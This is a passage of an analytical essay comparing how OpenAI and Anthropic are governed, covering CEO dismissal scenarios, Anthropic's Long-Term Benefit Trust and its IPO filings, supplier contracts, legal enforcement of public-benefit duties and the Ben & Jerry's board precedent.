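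Dismissing Altman would go much as before. The foundation could replace the company's directors if they refused to dismiss him, but nearly all of them also sit on the foundation's board, so the foundation would seldom have reason to use that power. If the directors did dismiss him, the staff could again threaten to leave. They may have more to lose than in 2023, since the returns on their shares are no longer capped.

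The attorneys general would make some difference to the outcome. Directors under pressure to resign could send them the evidence, and OpenAI could not rewrite its governance over a weekend without telling them. But an official inquiry takes months, and the staff's letter took one day. The directors would have to hold out without staff until the officials had reviewed the evidence, and they would probably settle first. The attorneys general also had power over the charity in 2023 and did not stop the settlement.

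### The same week at Anthropic

At Anthropic, the four directors chosen by the Trust could dismiss the chief executive without any founder's vote, whereas OpenAI's independent directors needed one. The trustees could also replace a director who backed down under pressure.

The Trust has a majority only if all four of its seats are full. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post written three weeks before the filing, loops (2026) found one of them empty because Jay Kreps had resigned in May and the trustees had not replaced him. For those months, the board had three directors from the Trust and three others, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, so the Trust did not have the majority it was entitled to. The chief executive breaks ties unless he has a conflict of interest. He would surely have one in a vote on his own job, but he could break a tie on whether to release a model.

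If the four directors did act, the founders could not remove them with the special share, because it does not vote on the Trust's seats. They would have to win over the employees. The chief executive's sister is the company's president, and the other founders have worked with both of them for years, so most of them would probably back him, and the staff would probably follow. The directors would then lose a vote, without a staff walkout or another company playing the part Microsoft did at OpenAI.

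A split among the founders would change this. OpenAI's crisis began when one of its founders, Ilya Sutskever, turned against Altman. One or two dissenters at Anthropic would achieve little, because four of the seven founders can still direct the special share. Without a majority among the founders, public shareholders' votes would decide how the share was used, and investors who had just watched the price fall would probably want the chief executive back. The dismissal would most likely survive if most of the founders supported it, and then they might not need the Trust.

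The design works better against pressure from outside. If investors wanted Anthropic to give up its limits on military use, they could not outvote the founders or choose most of the directors. Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote, according to a passage of the filing quoted by Lichtenberg. Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities under agreements the charities cannot revoke (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). The structure is a good defence for founders who want to be careful, but it gives the public much less protection if they stop being careful.

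### Suppliers with contracts instead of votes

Anthropic's business partners mostly hold shares without votes, and their influence comes from contracts. Rijo reports that Google can tie 30 billion dollars of funding to revenue targets, so holding back a profitable model could cost Anthropic money it had counted on. The targets are blacked out in the public copy, so outsiders cannot work out how long a pause the company could afford. The chipmaker Broadcom has agreed to accept up to 42 billion dollars in notes in place of rent for its equipment. The notes carry 9 per cent interest, or 13 per cent if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a breach period.

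*Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic also has 417 billion dollars of computing and infrastructure leases ahead of it. Mowshowitz puts its total computing commitments at about 800 billion dollars. A company with bills that large cannot stop selling for long, regardless of who sits on its board.

Still, Anthropic depends less on a single partner than OpenAI did. It has several suppliers, and by Mowshowitz's count it had about 131 billion dollars on hand, more than four times the funding that Google can tie to revenue. No one company could do what Microsoft did in 2023, although Google could come close, since it supplies Anthropic and runs a rival lab.

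### Who could take them to court?

The duty to serve humanity is hard to enforce in either company. OpenAI's foundation is a charity, so attorneys general can act if it neglects its purpose, and they can now cite specific promises. The jury in Musk's lawsuit did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its earlier promises. Anthropic's Trust is a "noncharitable purpose trust", a legal form that has a purpose instead of beneficiaries and falls outside the ordinary supervision of charities.

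The remaining control is the company's own legal duty to balance its interests. Delaware law lets shareholders sue a public benefit corporation for failing in this duty, but they need 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, 2 million dollars' worth if that is less. Going public will make it easier to sue Anthropic, because a worried donor could buy 2 million dollars' worth of shares, which is far less than 2 per cent of the company. Winning would be difficult, because courts defer to directors who make an informed decision without a personal interest in it, and there is no agreed measure of the company's purpose of "responsible development".

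ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) reports experts' comments to the Associated Press on public benefit corporations. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the example of Musk's purchase of Twitter. Twitter's directors could hardly refuse so high a price, whatever they thought of the buyer, but a public benefit corporation's directors could weigh other things. The law therefore gives directors a defence if they turn down money, but does little to make them turn it down. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said the real test would come when the public benefit "becomes costly".

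### The ice cream precedent

Fried and Reiter think overseers who use their power tend to defeat their own purpose. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted a board of independent directors who could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission and who chose their own successors. In 2021 those directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that they would not renew their Israeli licensee. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and state pension funds sold Unilever shares. In 2022 Unilever overruled the directors and gave the licensee permanent rights to sell in Israel and the territories it controls, which the directors had tried to prevent. Unilever later got rid of its ice cream business.

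The case does resemble OpenAI's, since in both a few people with a legal right and no money of their own imposed a large cost on a much richer partner, which found a way around them. Fried goes further and says that safety at OpenAI is worse overall because the directors acted. That depends on what would have happened if they had not acted, and the managers who complained to them might have left anyway. Three companies are too few to support a rule, and one of them, Anthropic, has not yet had a crisis.

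The scholars' best evidence may be what insiders did next. Sutskever and Murati both later founded companies, and according to Gioino, neither gave outside overseers the power to override investors.

### What Anthropic's trustees have done so far

The Trust's most visible acts have been appointments, including those of Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix, and Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms and its delay of Mythos did not test the Trust, because the managers wanted both. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. They can advise, and under the rules in force before the filing, Anthropic had to notify them before transferring a sufficiently capable model to anyone else.

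The trustees also have a public platform. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with commentary from the Trust, and in the foreword Daniela Amodei describes the company's progress and writes that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith." An annual page like this would have been useful to OpenAI's directors before 2023. It will be more useful if the trustees someday use it to disagree with the company.

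Trustees who are independent of investors may still be close to managers. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reports that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the Trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. This may not have affected his judgement as a trustee. But trustees who might want such a job have a reason to stay on good terms with the people they oversee, and a waiting period of a few years would remove the doubt.

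Critics have had more success in challenging the Trust's secrecy. On 7 October, loops called on Anthropic to publish the Trust's governing agreement, arguing that the public has an interest in who controls increasingly capable AI. Two weeks later, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, still described the Trust's rules as undisclosed. On 26 October, more than three years after setting up the Trust, Anthropic filed the trust and founder agreements with its other papers because it wanted to sell shares to the public.
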